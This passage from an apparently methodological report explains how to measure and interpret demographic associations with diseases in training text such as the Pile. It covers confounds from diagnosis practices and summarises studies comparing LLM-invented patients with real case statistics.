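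The main weakness of the relative association is that it depends on which diseases are on the list. Diabetes accounts for 22% of the mentions in the 15 rows, so its relative association partly compares diabetes with itself. Without diabetes in the baseline, the diabetes figure for Black patients falls to 0.90. Adding diseases that writers strongly connect with Black patients would raise the baseline and lower that figure further, even if the passages about diabetes stayed the same. Relative associations from studies with different lists are therefore not comparable.

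Linguists have long used nearly the same measure. Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, gives the formula for mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

mutual information = log₂ [p(x and y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))]

The part in square brackets is the relative association if x is a group, y is a disease and the probabilities are shares of all the group mentions counted. For Black people and diabetes, the mutual information is −0.12, where 0 would mean no special link.

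Kilgarriff also warns, crediting Dunning, that the measure is unreliable for rare events, usually meaning counts below five. For Indigenous people and "perforated ulcer", for example, two more mentions would raise the relative association from 0.35 to 0.59.

### What rankings can and can't show

Of Cross-Care's 15 rows, diabetes has the lowest tau (−0.8) when the groups' counts are compared with their rates. The highest is 0.4, for bronchitis, kidney disease and mental illness, and the average is −0.05. When the counts are compared with estimated case shares instead, tau ranges from 0.6 to 1.0 and averages 0.68.

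The second average does not show that the text is a fairly good guide to who has each disease, because the order of the case shares depends almost entirely on group size. For 13 of the 15 diseases, it is the same as the order of the population shares. A text that always mentioned larger groups more often than smaller ones, whatever the disease, would score 0.97.

The order in the text hardly changes either. White terms come first and Black terms second for all 15 diseases, and Indigenous terms come last for 14 of them. A nearly fixed order can't match rates that vary from one disease to another, so we would expect an average near zero even if the text contained some real information about disease. Neither average is therefore good evidence about whether the text contains such information.

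With so few groups, tau is also a coarse measure, because reversing one pair moves it by 0.2. The survey can't separate the Hispanic and Black diabetes rates, and swapping those two groups would change tau from −0.8 to −0.6. Five groups can be ordered in 120 ways, and 14 of these would score 0.6 or more against any given ranking. A random order therefore has a 12% chance of doing at least as well as the text did on diabetes. Chen and colleagues report tau without significance tests, which they consider inappropriate for this comparison.

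With only two sexes to rank, there is one pair, so tau can only be +1 or −1. Male terms make up 50.5% of the gender mentions near diabetes, but tau would be the same if they made up 99%. A single ranking error can also reverse the result. Cross-Care's printed ranking puts women first for diabetes, although its own rates are 1,020 per 10,000 for men and 890 for women. With the correct order, tau for that row is +1 instead of −1. Cross-Care's reported averages fit the correct order, so the error probably affects only the printed table.

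Tau is more useful for ranking the diseases within one group at a time. Group size then doesn't affect the ranking, because it is the same for every disease, and 15 diseases give 105 pairs to compare instead of ten. For women, tau measures whether diseases with a higher female share of gender mentions also have a higher female share of cases. Calculated from Cross-Care's figures, it is 0.37. The text follows the real differences to some extent but varies less. Women's share of mentions ranges from 37% to 52%, while their share of cases ranges from about 35% for heart attacks to about 70% for bronchitis.

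The same calculation for Black people, which compares their mention share for each disease with their rate relative to the average, gives a tau of −0.26. For example, Black people have the highest rate of hypertension of the five groups, but their share of mentions near hypertension is 28.8%, slightly below their average share for all 15 diseases.

Two unrelated rankings of 15 items typically give a tau within about 0.2 of zero, so the result for Black people could easily be due to chance, and the result for women is borderline. Two of the 15 diseases also have fewer than 300 mentions of the five groups. This version still tests whether the text reflects who has each disease, and it would be more informative with more diseases.

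### Why almost every difference is "significant"

The chi-square test is the usual way to check whether a set of counts could have come from a given distribution. For each group, the researcher works out how many mentions there would be if the text matched the case shares, squares the difference between the actual and expected counts, and divides by the expected count. The researcher then adds up the results for all the groups. With five groups, a total above 9.5 is significant at the 5% level, and the total for diabetes is about 72,000.

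That number mostly reflects how much text there is. Suppose mentions matched the case shares perfectly, except that half a percentage point had moved from White to Black people. That difference is too small to matter, but with 268,806 mentions the total would be about 55, far above the threshold. The row for "perforated ulcer" has only 193 mentions, so a shift ten times as large would give a total of about 4, which isn't significant.

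Kilgarriff argues that this problem is built into the study of language. People don't choose words at random, so the assumption of randomness is always false, and a test on a large enough sample will always reject it. To show this, he took 820 long texts from the British National Corpus, a collection of British writing and speech, and randomly split them into two equal piles, so any differences between the piles were arbitrary. One component of the chi-square calculation would average 0.5 per word if words were chosen at random, but it averaged 18.76 for the ten most common words.

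*Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) argues that the chi-square test can mislead because it treats every word as an independent observation, although words cluster within texts. In 409 works of fiction, male authors used the name "Matilda" 408 times and female authors 169 times. The chi-square test puts the probability of such a difference arising by chance below 0.0001. But all 408 of the men's uses were in one book, and only five books contained the name. A bootstrap test, which treats whole books as the units, gives a probability of 0.78.

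Lijffijt and colleagues accept Kilgarriff's criticism of chi-square but not his doubts about testing in general. They recommend tests that compare texts instead of words, such as the bootstrap. This seems right for disease mentions too, since they also cluster within documents. Chi-square is better suited to clinical trials, because each participant counts once. Zaaijer and Groen used it there to compare enrolment with disease burden.

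Even a well-designed test only shows whether a difference is likely to be due to chance. With a trillion words of text, it is usually more useful to ask whether the difference is big enough to matter.

### What to report

The most useful starting point is a table that lists each group's number of mentions, mention share and case share, along with the gap and ratio between the two shares. Readers can then recalculate the results with a different reference. Comparing relative association in the text with the same measure among patients shows whether a surplus or shortage of mentions is specific to the disease. Rankings are worth adding only if the study covers many diseases and ranks them within each group, and a chi-square total adds almost nothing.

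A fair summary for diabetes is that Black people account for about 27% of the mentions and 14% to 17% of the cases, a ratio of 1.6 to 1.9, and that this surplus of mentions is no larger than for other diseases. The case share is a range because the calculations above used different sources.

Every ratio also needs a margin of error that covers uncertainty in both the mentions and the prevalence figures. For the mentions, the researcher can use a bootstrap, drawing documents at random from the collection and putting each one back before the next draw, until the new set has as many documents as the original. The researcher recalculates the ratio for this set and repeats the process, typically 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. This requires counts for each document, so it helps to save them during the original search, not just the totals.

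Feldman and colleagues did this with studies as the units, and their results show why raw numbers can be misleading. Their articles on hepatitis had 1.8 million participants in total, yet the pooled gap for women was −6 points with a wide interval, from −17 to +6. The estimate was imprecise because the participants came from 1,131 articles of very different sizes.

The researcher can repeat the calculation with prevalence rates drawn from the range that the survey's standard errors allow. The resulting ratios vary widely for small groups. Uncertainty in the Indigenous diabetes rate alone puts that group's representation ratio between 2.3 and 4.2, compared with 1.6 to 1.9 for Black people.

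Standard errors don't account for the choice of source or how a group is defined. Sampling error in the Hispanic diabetes rate only moves that group's ratio between 0.34 and 0.39, while switching to the CDC's patient numbers raises it to 0.52. When two sources are defensible, publishing both results is better than giving one with a narrow interval.

Finally, making many comparisons can produce false positives. Five groups and 15 diseases make 75 ratios, so even if the text matched the cases perfectly, three or four of the 95% intervals would probably exclude 1 by chance. Zaaijer and Groen had this problem with 191 trial groups and used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected proportion of false positives among the significant results.

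## Telling a distorted text from a real difference in disease

Even when a gap between mentions and cases is far too large to be due to chance, writers may be mentioning a group too often, the health statistics may be missing some of its patients, or both. Black people account for about 27% of the group mentions near diabetes in the Pile but 14% to 17% of the recorded cases. Anyone who blames the text for this difference is assuming that the recorded cases are roughly right, and that assumption needs to be tested separately.

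### When the text and the statistics share an error

Doctors can only record a disease they look for, and writers mostly describe diagnosed patients. If doctors examine one group more often, that group will have more recorded cases and probably more case reports, studies and news stories.

Suppose two groups of equal size, C and D, both have a true prevalence of 10%. Doctors find 80% of the cases in C but only 50% in D, so the recorded prevalence is 8% in C and 5% in D. C therefore has 62% of the recorded cases, and if writers describe diagnosed patients in exact proportion, it also gets 62% of the mentions. The representation ratio is 1, which looks perfect, even though C has only half of the people who are ill.

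TechTarget's *Medical testing inequities contribute to racial bias in AI* reports on a study that found this kind of unequal testing in Michigan and Boston. The study matched White and Black emergency patients by sex, age, complaint and triage score, and found that the White patients received medical tests at a 4.5% higher rate. If a hospital counts untested patients as healthy, its data will understate illness among Black patients. The difference is too small to explain a gap like the one for diabetes, but the study only covered people who had already reached a hospital.

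The same cause can also inflate both a group's official disease figures and how often text links the group to the disease. For example, a screening campaign aimed at one group finds cases that doctors would otherwise have missed, and it produces leaflets and articles that name the group. Agreement between text and official figures is therefore weaker evidence of a real difference than it seems, because both depend on who got a diagnosis.

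### Checks on the statistics and the text

The most useful check compares diagnosed disease with measured disease, in a sample that doesn't depend on who has seen a doctor. *Prevalence of Total, Diagnosed, and Undiagnosed Diabetes in Adults* (Gwira, Fryar and Gu, 2024) describes how NHANES does this for diabetes. Someone who reports no diagnosis is counted as having undiagnosed diabetes if their fasting blood sugar is at least 126 milligrams per decilitre, or if their haemoglobin A1c, which reflects blood sugar over the past few months, is at least 6.5%. Between August 2021 and August 2023, 11.3% of adults had diagnosed diabetes and another 4.5% had undiagnosed diabetes.

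Comparing people of similar age and origin also helps. The total prevalence of diabetes is 3.6% among adults aged 20 to 39 and 27.3% among those aged 60 and over. Labels such as "Asian" and "Hispanic" also combine groups with different rates. In the CDC's figures for 2019 to 2021, 12.2% of Filipino adults in the United States had diagnosed diabetes, compared with 6.1% of Korean adults. Among Hispanic adults, the rate ranged from 5.0% for people of South American origin to 13.3% for Puerto Ricans. Most passages mention neither age nor birthplace, so researchers usually can't divide the mentions by subgroup. They can still use each subgroup's rate to recalculate the case shares and check whether the gap remains.

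Older figures matter because training text accumulates over decades. Hu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Diabetes prevalence and management patterns in US adults, 2001–2023*, found that total diabetes rose from 10.0% of adults in 2001–2002 to 15.1% in 2021–2023, with increases among Hispanic, Black and White adults. If the increases were roughly proportional, each group's share of cases barely changed, and the age of the text makes little difference. For other conditions, the order of the groups has reversed within a few years.

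Someone also has to read a sample of the passages to remove false matches and see why writers named the group. For example, the sentence "Diabetes is more common among Black, Hispanic and Indigenous Americans" adds one mention to each group, although one of them has many times more patients than another. A text full of such sentences would over-represent small groups with high rates without misleading anyone about risk. That may account for some of the surplus of Indigenous mentions near diabetes. It can't be the whole explanation, because Hispanic people have about the same age-adjusted rate as Black people but only a third as many mentions.

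The last check is to calculate how wrong the statistics would have to be for the text to be right.

### How wrong the diabetes figures would have to be

A group's tipping point is the prevalence at which its case share would equal its mention share, if the figures for all the other groups stayed the same:

tipping point = [m ÷ (1 − m)] × (S ÷ w)

Here m is the group's mention share, w is its population share in per cent, and S is the sum of prevalence × population share over the other groups. For Black people, m is 0.273, w is 12.05 and S is about 82,800, using the rates per 10,000 in Cross-Care and the census shares from Hansen and colleagues. Since m ÷ (1 − m) is about 0.375, the result is 0.375 × 82,800 ÷ 12.05, or about 2,580 per 10,000, compared with a recorded rate of 1,310.

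| Group | Recorded rate per 10,000 | Tipping point | Tipping point ÷ recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 860 | 780 | 0.91 |
| Black | 1,310 | 2,580 | 1.97 |
| Hispanic | 1,320 | 390 | 0.30 |
| Asian | 1,140 | 1,860 | 1.63 |
| Indigenous | 2,350 | 7,290 | 3.1 |

The White gap is too small to interpret. The Hispanic gap is the easiest to judge, because missed diagnoses would only make it wider. The text could be right about Hispanic people only if about 70% of those who report a diabetes diagnosis did not have the disease. The Asian tipping point of 18.6% is well above the 12.2% for Filipino adults, the highest rate in any Asian subgroup the CDC lists. The Indigenous figure is high partly because the group is defined narrowly. The broader definition, which counts 1.1% of adults as Indigenous, lowers it to about 4,500, still nearly twice the recorded rate.

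Missed diagnoses are a serious possibility for Black people. If doctors had missed half of all cases, the recorded rate would be half the true one. The CDC's estimates for 2017 to 2020 count both diagnosed and undiagnosed diabetes. The case shares below are calculated from its estimates of the number of adults with diabetes in 2021.

| Group | Diagnosed | Undiagnosed | Total | Share of diagnosed cases | Share of all cases |
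|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11.0% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 60.5% | 58.0% |
| Black | 12.7% | 4.7% | 17.4% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Hispanic | 11.1% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 17.0% | 18.1% |
| Asian | 11.3% | 5.4% | 16.7% | 6.1% | 7.1% |

About 27% of Black adults with diabetes had no diagnosis, compared with 20% of White adults with diabetes. But counting undiagnosed cases raises the Black share of people with diabetes only from 13.6% to 14.2%, because every other group has undiagnosed cases too.

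Undiagnosed cases also change the tipping point. For a fair comparison, every group's rate has to include them, and the Black rate would then have to be about 37% to match the mentions. The measured Black rate is 17.4%, and the top of its 95% range is 19.8%. The 37% figure uses the diagnosed rate for Indigenous adults because the CDC gives no undiagnosed figure for them, but the group is too small to affect the result much.

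The CDC estimates that 38.1 million adults had diabetes, of whom 8.7 million didn't know it. If the Black share of all cases were 27.3%, Black adults would make up about 6.4 million of those 8.7 million, or 74%. The CDC estimates that they make up 1.4 million, or 16%.

The newest figures are less precise. Hu and colleagues put total diabetes in 2021–2023 at 23.3% for Black adults, 15.9% for Hispanic adults and 13.4% for White adults. On these figures, Black people would have about 19% of the cases. The 95% range for the Black figure runs from 15.3% to 33.9%. At the top of that range, Black people would have about 26% of the cases, close to their share of mentions. For the two shares to match, the figures for other groups would also have to be too high. This is possible, but the more precise estimate from 2017 to 2020 better matches the date of the Pile.

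The result doesn't depend on Cross-Care's rates either. The American Diabetes Association's *Statistics About Diabetes*, which draws on CDC figures from January 2026, gives a diagnosed rate of 12.2% for Black adults in 2021–2023. Given its rates for the other groups, the actual rate for Black adults would have to be about 22%, or 1.8 times the recorded rate, to explain the surplus of Black mentions. Undiagnosed diabetes therefore can't plausibly explain it.

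Errors in the count of mentions could explain the surplus of diabetes mentions for Black people. The same calculation in reverse shows that the surplus would disappear if 49% of the matches for Black people were false. Smaller errors would be enough in combination. With both hypothetical corrections from the section on counting, for false matches and for White patients whose race writers leave out, the Black share of diabetes mentions falls from 27.3% to about 15%, which is in line with the cases. Better prevalence figures are unlikely to change the conclusion, so the next step for diabetes is to read the passages. This would also separate false matches, which are the researcher's mistake, from the habit of leaving out White patients' race, which is a real feature of the text.

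### Autism and an order that reversed

Unlike diabetes, autism has no blood test that researchers can give to a random sample. The official US figures instead count children whose records contain a diagnosis or something equivalent. The CDC's Autism and Developmental Disabilities Monitoring Network has reported these figures for eight-year-olds in selected communities every two years since 2000.

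Gallin, Kolevzon and colleagues (2024) collected the network's results by race in *Racial Differences in the Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorder*. The table shows cases per 1,000 children. The 2022 figures come from *Prevalence and Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children* by Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025).

| Year | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
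|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 5.9 | – |
| 2010 | 15.8 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| 2014 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 14.0 | 13.5 |
| 2016 | 18.5 | 18.3 | 15.4 | 17.9 |
| 2018 | 21.2 | 22.3 | 22.5 | 22.2 |
| 2020 | 24.3 | 29.3 | 31.6 | 33.4 |
| 2022 | 27.7 | 36.6 | 33.0 | 38.2 |

White children had the highest rate until 2016 and the lowest of these four groups from 2018 on. The recorded rate for Black children rose fivefold in 16 years, while the rate for White children almost tripled.

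Some of the change may come from the method. In *Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 8 Years*, the network's report for 2016, experienced clinicians reviewed each child's file and decided whether the child had autism. In the report for 2018, *Prevalence and Characteristics of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 8 Years*, a diagnosis, a special education classification or a medical billing code in the records was enough. The network also replaced two of its 11 sites between the two reports, and the Hispanic rate rose from 15.4 to 22.5 over the same period.

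But the method can't explain everything, because the network kept the 2018 definition for 2020 and 2022, and the gap between White children and groups with higher prevalence widened. Gallin and colleagues also cite a study of medical records from nearly every state. Among children born in 2009, prevalence was highest in White children, and among those born in 2013, it was highest in Black children.

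A real change in who has autism is an unlikely explanation. Gallin and colleagues note that autism is highly heritable and that its prevalence worldwide doesn't vary significantly by ethnicity, and a population's genes don't change in a decade. They suggest that possible causes include changes in screening and diagnosis, health insurance, immigration policy and the education of minority groups. There is direct evidence that doctors used to give Black children other diagnoses. In a study of 406 children in Philadelphia that the review cites, Black children with autism were 5.1 times as likely as White children to have first been diagnosed with adjustment disorder, a reaction to stress.

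The latest figures probably aren't a full count either. In 2022, recorded autism prevalence ranged from 9.7 per 1,000 in Laredo, Texas, to 53.1 in part of San Diego. According to KSL's *Autism rate continues to rise, CDC says*, the CDC team wrote that differences between communities might come from the availability of services and from diagnostic practices.

Shaw and colleagues also report that 52.8% of Black children with autism had an intellectual disability, compared with 32.7% of White children with autism. If these shares apply to all the children counted (39% had no information on cognitive ability), about 19 in 1,000 Black children had both conditions, compared with 9 in 1,000 White children. On the same assumption, autism without intellectual disability was about equally common, at 17 per 1,000 Black children and 19 per 1,000 White children. Clinicians may still miss milder autism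 more often in Black children, because milder autism is easier to overlook.

A text that matched the official figures for autism would therefore reflect who was evaluated in a certain period. If a text about equal numbers of White and Black children mentioned autism in proportion to the 2006 rates, White children would have 58% of the mentions. Their representation ratio would be 1 against the 2006 figures but 1.34 against the 2022 figures, so a researcher using the later figures could report that the text stereotypes autism as a White condition. Neither set of figures measures how common autism really was in each group.

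### Kidney disease and a formula that included race

The way doctors measured kidney disease used to depend on the patient's race. Doctors usually use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. The equation that most US laboratories adopted after 2009 also used the patient's age and sex, and multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. A result below 60 that lasts for at least three months counts as chronic kidney disease.

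A White patient and a Black patient of the same age and sex, with the same creatinine level, might both get a result of 55 from the equation before any adjustment for race. The White patient's result stays below the threshold of 60, while the multiplier raises the Black patient's to 64. It moved every Black patient with an unadjusted result between about 52 and 60 above the threshold.

In 2021, a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended a new equation that leaves out race. Its designers refitted the whole formula, so it gives lower results than the old one for Black patients and slightly higher results for everyone else. More Black patients and fewer others now fall below 60, with no change in their kidneys.

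Text that matched the official figures from before 2021 would reflect the formula's assumption about Black patients as well as how common the disease was among them. Comparing diagnosed with measured disease doesn't help, because the old formula affected both. Researchers would need to calculate prevalence with each formula from the creatinine levels that NHANES records. If a group is over-represented in the text relative to one estimate but not the other, the text alone can't be the reason.

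Cross-Care's kidney figures date from 2018, when the old equation was in use, so they too could understate early kidney disease among Black adults. The Pile also predates the change, so its text describes patients whom doctors had classified in the same way.

### Tuberculosis and place of birth

The recorded differences in tuberculosis are mostly real, but much of the apparent difference between races is due to where people were born. In recent years, about three-quarters of the people diagnosed with tuberculosis in the United States were born in another country. Many of them caught the infection before they arrived and became ill years later. The rate of tuberculosis among people born in other countries is more than ten times the rate among people born in the United States.

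An invented example shows how this produces a gap between racial groups. Suppose that tuberculosis affects 1 in 100,000 people born in the country and 15 in 100,000 people born abroad, whatever their race. Suppose also that 5% of group E and 65% of group F were born abroad.

| | Group E | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| Rate among people born in the country | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rate among people born abroad | 15.0 | 15.0 |
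| Share born abroad | 5% | 65% |
| Overall rate per 100,000 | 1.7 | 10.1 |

F's overall rate is six times E's, although people with the same kind of birthplace have the same risk in both groups. A text that matched the overall rates would reflect migration patterns and how common tuberculosis is in the countries people came from. It would describe US patients accurately, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that F's members are more susceptible.

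Comparing people with the same birthplace shows how much of a real difference in disease rates is not explained by birthplace. Among people born in the United States, Black people still have several times the tuberculosis rate of White people, probably in large part because of poverty, housing and access to care.

The date of the text also matters. Old books in RedPajama may account for some of the surplus of mentions of White people that Hansen and colleagues found near tuberculosis, because the disease was a common cause of death among White Europeans and Americans in the nineteenth century. An accurate biography of a White writer who died of it in 1850 would still widen the gap between the text and today's figures. Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the count without books and historical articles.

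### Schizophrenia and anorexia

Psychiatric diagnoses often cannot be compared with measured disease, because no laboratory test can establish who has the condition. The record consists of clinicians' judgements, which can differ for patients with similar symptoms.

Black patients in the United States are more than twice as likely as White patients to be diagnosed with schizophrenia, according to research that Gallin and colleagues cite. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that part of this difference comes from misdiagnosis. Among patients diagnosed with schizophrenia at one outpatient clinic, African American patients were more likely than White patients to screen positive for fairly severe depression, which suggests that clinicians had overlooked mood symptoms. Other studies have found that Black patients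 with mood symptoms tend to be diagnosed with a schizophrenia-spectrum disorder, while similar White patients tend to be diagnosed with a mood disorder.

The error is in the opposite direction for anorexia nervosa. McCalla and colleagues describe an entrenched picture of the typical patient as a thin, White, affluent girl. They say it contributes to missed diagnoses among men, ethnic minorities and poorer people, even when these patients meet objective criteria such as significant weight loss.

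In both cases, a text that matched the recorded figures would reproduce clinicians' expectations. The text and the record can also reinforce each other, because clinicians learn from textbooks what a typical patient looks like, their diagnoses become the statistics, and the next textbook cites those statistics. A researcher who found close agreement between text and record could not tell from the shares whether women really make up that proportion of people with anorexia.

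The best available substitute for a laboratory test is a community sample in which interviewers ask everyone the same questions, and someone who doesn't know their race or sex diagnoses them from the answers. This removes the effect of differences in who seeks help and reduces the effect of expectations. The method can't correct for a definition that fits some groups badly. For example, McCalla and colleagues mention that depression in men often appears as irritability, aggression or drug use, while standard screening tools look for sadness and hopelessness.

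Language models don't necessarily repeat clinicians' errors. McCalla and colleagues gave ten configurations of language models 1,152 invented case descriptions, changing only the patient's demographic details. When the description clearly fitted anorexia, the models almost always diagnosed it. When it was ambiguous, the odds of an anorexia diagnosis were less than half as high for women as for men (odds ratio 0.43), the reverse of the stereotype. The odds of a diagnosis of major depression were six times as high for Black patients as for White ones. The experiment shows that the demographic details changed the diagnosis, but not why.

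### Accuracy, cause and use

An association that passes all these checks is accurate, but the checks don't show what causes it or whether a model may use it for an individual patient. People who agree on the figures can disagree about both.

This happens in *Same child, different risk*, a study of childhood obesity by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026). The team asked seven chatbots which of two ten-year-olds had the higher risk of obesity. The children differed in one respect, such as race or family income. The prompts described both children as healthy and said that "all other conditions are equal". A second version gave both children the same risk factor, such as too little sleep. The questions covered six topics, from diet to genetics, and the team took the majority answer from three attempts.

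In the second version, six of the seven models chose the Black child over the White child for at least four of the six topics. DeepSeek and Gemini did so for all six, while ChatGPT always rated the two children equally. The models were even more consistent about income, choosing the poorer child in 40 of 42 comparisons.

Wang, Liu and their co-authors accept that these answers agree with the statistics, calling the models' attributions "not factually baseless". Obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the United States than among White children. But they argue that when a model picks the Black child with no information about either child's life, it treats race itself as the cause of the risk. In their view, race is standing in for unequal exposure to things like poor food and unsafe neighbourhoods. They similarly see income as a marker of a child's surroundings, not a trait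 of the child.

One reply is that when a model has only group averages to go on, its best guess is the group with the higher rate, and choosing that group needn't imply any theory of why the rate is higher. The paper concedes that no one can tell from the answers which causal explanation, if any, lies behind them.

The wording of the prompt makes this harder to resolve. If "all other conditions are equal" covers income, diet and neighbourhood, it rules out the causes that the authors consider important. The children's risks should then be much closer together, and confidently choosing the Black child would be a mistake. But the phrase could also mean only that the prompt contains no other differences, in which case the group averages still apply. A better test would state the family's income, food and surroundings for both children, adding one detail at a time, and check whether the model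 becomes less likely to choose by race. If it doesn't, the authors' objection would be much stronger.

The genetics prompts come closest to such a test. In them, both parents of each child had obesity, so the children had the same family history of obesity. All the models except ChatGPT still chose the minority child in all or most of the racial comparisons. The researchers suspect that mentioning genetics led the models to treat a difference between populations as a biological fact about one child. This is plausible, but the prompts didn't mention the families' circumstances, which could still differ.

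The authors say that ChatGPT's equal ratings for the children might be the fairer response, but might also come from training to avoid sensitive subjects and could hide useful information about who is at risk. They don't claim to know which model had the right balance.

The case for using base rates, meaning how common a disease is before the doctor considers any symptoms, rests on Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

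The likelihood ratio of a symptom or test result is how many times more often it appears in people with the disease than in people without it. In the report's first example, 1% of group A and 3% of group B had a disease. If a patient has a symptom with a likelihood ratio of 10, the chance of disease is about 9% for a patient from A and 24% for one from B. A doctor who ignored this difference would either order too many tests for A or miss cases in B. If the patient instead has a positive result on a very accurate test, with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the chances are about 91% and 97%, and the patient's group hardly matters.

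A base rate is most useful at the start, when a doctor is deciding what to look for, and it should give way to more specific information. In the tuberculosis example, members of group F had an average rate of 10.1 per 100,000, but those born in the country had a rate of 1.0. If a model was given the birthplace of a patient born in the country and still used the average for the patient's race, it would overstate the risk tenfold. Asking patients where they have lived is a better use of the association than guessing from their appearance.

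The argument also works only if the base rate is accurate. Suppose schizophrenia affects 1% of people in each of two groups, but misdiagnosis has doubled the recorded rate in one of them to 2%. If two patients, one from each group, had the same symptoms, with a likelihood ratio of 10, a model that relied on the records would put the chance of schizophrenia at 17% for the patient from the group with the inflated rate and 9% for the other. If doctors relied on these estimates, they would diagnose more schizophrenia in the group with the inflated rate, and the next set of statistics would seem to confirm the model's estimate.

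## Comparing the patients that models invent with real patients

Researchers can also check what a model writes against health statistics. In the standard test, they ask a model for a short case of a named disease, let it choose the patient, and repeat the request hundreds of times. Software extracts each patient's race and gender, and the researchers compare each group's share of the invented patients with its share of real cases. Invented patients are easier to count than mentions in training text, because each answer describes one patient and the prompts ask for demographic details.

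Zack and colleagues used a method that most later studies follow. They wrote ten prompts, which asked for anything from a case report to a one-line summary, and ran each prompt 100 times for each of 18 diagnoses. This produced 1,000 patients per diagnosis, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of seven percentage points. They set GPT-4's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to 0.7. Other values between 0 and 1 gave similar results.

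### GPT-4's patients

The mix of patients GPT-4 invented differed significantly from the US figures for every disease, except in the gender splits for prostate cancer and pre-eclampsia, which each affect only one sex. With 1,000 patients per disease, even small differences can be statistically significant, but many of these were very large. Of the 1,000 invented patients with sarcoidosis, 966 were Black, 835 were women and 810 were Black women. Black patients make up about 38% of real US cases.

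Among the patients whose gender GPT-4 stated, 97% of those with rheumatoid arthritis and 96% of those with multiple sclerosis were women. Both diseases are more common in women, but GPT-4 exaggerated the difference. For diseases that affect the sexes about equally, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer, it wrote mostly about men. It generally underrepresented Hispanic and Asian patients, except in stereotyped conditions such as hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where it overrepresented them.

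Zack and colleagues also added the phrase "I am a medical educator in" followed by a country. Naming the United States changed little, but naming Canada or Norway produced many more White patients for most diseases, even though, according to the paper, Canada's population is more diverse than that of the United States. Sarcoidosis and hepatitis B were exceptions. Every version produced too many Black patients with sarcoidosis and too many Asian patients with hepatitis B.

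### Reasoning models and larger models

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, so they might recall the statistics and choose patients more carefully. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the test on two of them, OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They generated 36,000 cases across the same 18 conditions, specifying a US population, and counted a gap of more than 20 percentage points as a significant misrepresentation.

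| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median excess of Black patients, in points | 15 | 44 | 31 |
| Conditions with a gap above 20 points for at least one race | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions with a gap above 20 points for gender | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The reasoning models did no better than GPT-4 on race, and probably worse. The comparison isn't exact, because Docking and colleagues took GPT-4's figures from the earlier study. The medians also depend on the list of diseases, which includes several that are more common in Black people. The excess varied widely between conditions, from −12 to +75 points for o3-mini and from −21 to +81 for DeepSeek-R1.

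The team also read DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for 20 of the cases. The reasons for the choice of patient often included phrases such as "more prevalent in" but never a figure. Prevalence is the rate of a disease within a group, not the group's share of all cases. In the earlier example, a model that always picked the group with the highest rate would make every patient a member of group B, although most real patients belonged to group A. Twenty cases are too few to show that DeepSeek-R1 generally confuses rates with case shares, but this mistake would explain much of the difference between invented and real patients.

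Larger models don't necessarily do better. In *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) had seven older open models write 140,000 patient records for 20 diseases. The larger models generally left out fewer details, but their patients' demographics were further from those of real patients. For example, Qwen-14B made 97.3% of its multiple sclerosis patients women, compared with 75.8% in reality, and Llama 2 13B made 95.7% of its hypertension patients men, compared with about half in reality. Within the Yi family, the smaller model overrepresented White patients by an average of 14 percentage points, while the larger one overrepresented Black patients by 15.

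### Errors that cancel out

In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) applied the test to 15 heart and circulatory conditions, using 15,000 cases from GPT-4 and 15,000 from the newer GPT-4o. GPT-4 made 901 of 1,000 heart failure patients men, though only about half of real patients are men. GPT-4 over-represented men in 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points.

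GPT-4o only partly improved on this. It over-represented men in 11 conditions, by an average of 19 percentage points, and women in the other four, by an average of 17. Because these errors partly cancel, the average excess of men across all 15 conditions is only about 9 points, but the typical error for a single condition is about 19. For heart attacks, 927 of 1,000 invented patients were men, compared with about 61% of real patients.

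In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked the Chinese models Qwen (Alibaba), Ernie (Baidu) and Baichuan to invent patients with hypertension, diabetes and hepatitis B. After discarding incomplete cases and patients from outside China, they compared the sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance of the patients in the remaining 8,289 cases with national surveys.

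Taken together, the three models wrote about too many men and too many people with high incomes and a good education. For diabetes, Liu and colleagues report significant differences in the pooled cases only for sex and income. But the results for each model show large errors in ethnicity and education too:

| Share of invented diabetes patients | Qwen | Ernie | Baichuan | Simple average | National survey |
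|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an ethnic minority | 20.2% | 2.1% | 0% | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| With low education | 14.9% | 84.1% | 27.0% | 42.0% | 45.5% |

The averages across models, calculated here from the paper's figures, are close to the survey, but no single model is, so they don't show what any one user would get. A student who used Baichuan would never see a diabetes patient from an ethnic minority, and one who used Qwen would see nearly three times too many. Some of this difference may come from temperature settings, which the researchers left at each model's default (0.3 for Baichuan and 0.85 for Qwen).

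Image generators make different errors from text models. In *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*, Wiegand, Jung and colleagues (2025) had raters classify 9,060 generated pictures of patients with 29 diseases. White people made up between 28% and 87% of the patients, depending on the generator, compared with 20% in the pooled data on real patients. The text models in Docking's study mainly over-represented Black patients, so AI models do not share one demographic bias in medicine.

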